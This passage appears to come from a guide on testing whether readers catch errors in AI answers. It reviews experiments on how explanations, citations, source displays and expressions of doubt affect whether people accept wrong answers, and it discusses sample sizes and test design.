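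The Pew Research Center's researchers could have missed some clicks, because they matched clicks against only the first three links in each overview and collected the overviews in April, when some of the links may have changed. A low click rate also doesn't prove that people were careless, since someone looking up a film's running time may have no reason to check it. To find out whether readers catch mistakes, an evaluator has to show them answers that contain mistakes.

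### Setting up the experiment

The basic experiment varies one feature of the answers and keeps everything else the same. For the employee handbook, an evaluator might write one correct and one incorrect answer to each of 20 questions, then randomly choose which readers see links to the handbook. Every reader gets ten correct answers and ten incorrect ones, and decides whether to accept each.

The evaluator records how many wrong and right answers readers accept, how often they open a source, and how long they take. Acceptance of right answers matters because a display that made readers reject everything would be useless, even though they would catch every mistake.

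Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used a similar design in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems that most could follow but not solve, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly, which gave them a reason to read carefully.

Their main measure is "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Like the justified share of declines, it depends on the mix of cases in the test. If readers accept 68% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones, false trust is 41% when half of all answers are wrong but 3.5% when 5% are. An evaluator should therefore report the two acceptance rates separately.

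People also check more when someone is watching. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 16 people solved problems with ChatGPT on a video call while thinking aloud, and they clicked on sources 63.8% of the time. In a later online experiment with prepared answers, the rate was 25.8%. The tasks differed in other ways, but both rates are far above the 1% that Chapekis and colleagues observed, so experiments probably overstate how much people check in everyday use.

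The number of participants a test needs depends on the size of the effect it is meant to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 78% to 68% in how often readers accept wrong answers, an evaluator needs about 305 judgements of wrong answers for each display. If each person judges ten wrong answers, and judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the evaluator needs about 58 people per display.

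Asking readers how much they trust a system is much easier than testing whether they check its answers, but a rise in trust is good only if the answers are right. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems. With every system, the students hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time. Their satisfaction scores were still mostly above 4 out of 5, even for Qwen, whose references the researchers had rated among the worst.

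### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2024) varied the length of explanations while keeping the answers the same. Each of the 179 participants saw 40 answers from a language model and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

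Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen right answer and wrong answer, they rated the right one more likely to be correct about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. Guessing would give about 50%. In the same team's tests, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

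Most participants knew little about the subjects, so they had nothing to compare a longer explanation with. When they overruled the model on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

A smaller experiment suggests a medium length might be best. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 people judged 15 AI answers to critical-thinking questions. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them afterwards into short, medium and long. When the AI was wrong, participants noticed 25% of the time with short answers, 54% with medium ones and 31% with long ones.

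Twenty-four participants are too few to establish a best length. The 95% ranges overlap, at 36% to 71% for medium answers, 13% to 42% for short ones and 17% to 49% for long ones. The small number of questions is an even greater limitation. Only seven answers were wrong, or two or three for each length if they were evenly spread, so one unusually obvious mistake could produce the whole pattern. Even with more participants, the researchers would need many more questions, each with short, medium and long versions of the same wrong answer.

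They also put every error in the final conclusion and left the reasoning before it intact, so a reader could spot the mistake by noticing that the two didn't match. Readers don't get that clue when a figure in the middle of a report is invented.

The evidence that longer answers make readers more confident is much stronger than the evidence for an ideal length. Longer answers also tend to contain more errors, so an extra paragraph could make a reader more confident in a less accurate answer.

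### Explanations and links to sources

Kim and colleagues tested explanations and sources together in their online experiment. Each of 308 people answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (they don't). Theta's answer was right or wrong, came with or without an explanation, and had three links below it or none. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once.

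| What readers saw | Accepted right answer | Accepted wrong answer | Opened a source for wrong answer | Minutes spent on wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | – | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | – | 1.05 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 27.9% | 1.39 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 22.1% | 1.44 |

Without help, readers accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. The differences between displays are therefore more informative than the percentages.

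Adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong ones by almost 5. It also made readers less curious. Without sources, the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer fell from 65% to 28%. Adding sources to an answer without an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. If the answer already had an explanation, adding sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers by only about 6 points.

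Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. Readers rejected wrong answers 24.2% of the time when they left the available sources closed, and still only 37.0% of the time when they opened one. People who open sources may be more careful to begin with, so opening them may not explain the whole difference.

Some explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Readers accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction like this, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Most readers either missed the contradictions or ignored them.

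Which display is best depends on how often the system is right. In the experiment, where half of the answers were right, readers chose correctly 52.6% of the time with sources alone and 51.5% with both sources and an explanation. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and readers had behaved the same way, those figures would have been 69.2% and 74.2%, but readers who accepted every answer would have been right 90% of the time. When a system is usually right, readers who check poorly can do worse than readers who don't check at all, so a display has to help readers accept more of the right answers as well as reject more of the wrong ones.

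### Whether citations make readers too trusting

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Some people saw relevant citations, while others saw links taken at random from answers to other people's questions.

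Answers with citations got higher trust ratings than answers without them, but five citations did no better than one. The paper's summary reports that even random citations raised trust. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because random citations earned lower ratings than relevant ones. The paper directly compares random citations with none only for answers whose citations people checked. Answers with random citations averaged 7.55 in that comparison, and answers without citations averaged 7.73, a difference that could be due to chance.

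People also gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, meaning those where they hovered over a citation to see its web address (193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%). Seeing an irrelevant address could lower someone's trust. But participants chose which answers to check, and people are more likely to check an answer they already doubt, which would produce the same pattern.

The two experiments mostly measured different things. Kim and colleagues counted how often people accepted wrong answers, whereas Ding and colleagues collected ratings without recording whether the answers were right. Kim and colleagues also collected ratings. When they added sources to wrong answers that had no explanation, readers' rating of how well the response justified its answer rose from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, but acceptance fell from 78.2% to 68.2%. A researcher who saw only the ratings would have concluded that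 sources made readers easier to mislead.

The quality of the sources also differed. Kim and colleagues used real, relevant and generally accurate pages, so a reader who opened one could often find evidence against a wrong answer. Public systems often cite pages that don't support the claim, and a page can contain the same mistake as the answer. Neither experiment measured how often people accept a wrong answer with an irrelevant citation, such as the claim that contractors get no leave with a link to the passage about where to send requests.

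A much larger experiment supports the idea that links alone raise trust. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as inflation and vaccines. On average, references raised trust about as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. References also led people to click more and spend longer on the answers, so links can increase both trust and checking. The effect on trust varied by question and was clear on only three of the nine.

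Readers also seem to prefer answers with more citations, regardless of the citations' quality. In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), people put their own questions to two unnamed AI search systems at once and voted for the better answer. The researchers used about 12,000 votes to estimate how features of an answer relate to its chance of winning, on a scale where 0 means no relation. The estimate was 0.209 for the number of citations and 0.334 for length.

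In a sample of about 800 conversations, a language model checked the citations against the pages. Citations that supported their claims scored 0.29, and irrelevant ones scored 0.27. Contradictory citations had no clear relation to the votes. These figures are correlations, so some other quality of the winning answers could be responsible. Still, a developer who trains a system on votes like these could reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

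### When the system voices doubt or declines

Readers are less confident in answers that express doubt. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, people were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those that began "I am sure". The researchers then kept only the judgements where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, to estimate the effect of always matching the two. In that subset, readers' confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

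However, the readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. They could tell when to doubt the model but had only their own knowledge to use instead. A retrieval-grounded system can give such readers sources to check, so it makes sense to put a link next to any expression of doubt.

Marking doubtful text can also discourage readers from checking. Li and Aral highlighted phrases in orange to indicate low AI confidence and, in some answers, highlighted others in green to indicate high confidence. Both versions lowered trust compared with answers that had no highlighting, and orange alone lowered it more. People who saw highlighting also clicked less and spent less time on the answers. The experiment didn't compare right answers with wrong ones, so the lower trust could be sensible caution or needless suspicion.

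None of these experiments included a refusal. The closest evidence is the study of clinicians who missed more conditions when an AI system withheld its predictions. A company could fill this gap in its own test by showing some readers the reply that the retrieved passages give no figure for contractors. It could then ask them how many days of leave contractors get and what they would do next. Anyone who answers "none" to the first question has misread the refusal. Comparing two or three wordings would take little effort and be more useful than asking which one people like.

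### Ways of displaying the evidence

Most readers won't open a link, so a designer can show the supporting sentence beside the claim. The closest design researchers have tested is a sidebar with a card for each source, level with its citation in the text. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025), 394 people used an AI search assistant to write a short essay on a debated subject, such as universal health care. One group saw no sources. The others saw the same cards, each with a title, site name and extract, in one of four places.

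People hovered over cards far more often when the cards were always visible. They did so an average of 24.0 times with cards in the sidebar and 26.7 times with a list below each answer, compared with 3.8 times when the list was folded away and 5.2 times with pop-up cards, which appeared only when the mouse passed over a citation. Some of this difference is probably accidental, because visible cards take up more of the screen. Clicks were rare with every display, from 0.32 per person with the pop-up cards to 0.85 with the folded list. The pop-up cards may have made clicking unnecessary by showing the extract at once, so a low click rate can mean that a display works well.

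The sidebar was also the only display that clearly raised agreement with the position under discussion, compared with showing no sources. He and Liu tested many such relationships, so this result could be due to chance. If the effect is real, it is a reason for caution as well as a reason to use the sidebar, because evidence beside the text could also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

*Seeing to Think* (He and Liu, 2026) describes a second essay experiment, with 372 people. As the number of citations in the answers rose, people using the sidebar wrote essays that scored higher for critical thinking than those by people using other displays. A program scored the essays. Participants had to cite at least four sources, which gave them more reason to read the sources than most people have. Neither experiment included deliberately wrong answers, so the results don't show whether the sidebar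 helps readers catch mistakes.

Another design presents the case against an answer as well as the case for it. Palod and colleagues' figures imply these acceptance rates:

| What readers saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Explanation in favour | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |

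Only showing arguments for and against lowered acceptance of wrong answers by more than a point or two while raising acceptance of right ones. But each group had only 25 people, and each person judged four wrong answers. The margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 14 points, which is larger than the 11- or 12-point gap between one-sided and two-sided explanations. Two-sided explanations are worth testing on a larger scale, especially since a retrieval-grounded system could take the opposing evidence from its documents instead of having a model compose it.

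A supporting sentence alone may not be enough for readers to catch a wrong answer, as the handbook example shows. If the system says that contractors get 60 days of leave and displays the rule for employees beside that claim, a hurried reader may notice only that the number matches. The display could also highlight "Employees", the word that doesn't match the claim, and add the sentence about contractors' individual agreements. A company could test this display against plain links below the answer, using both right answers and wrong answers of this kind, and keep whichever leads readers to accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.
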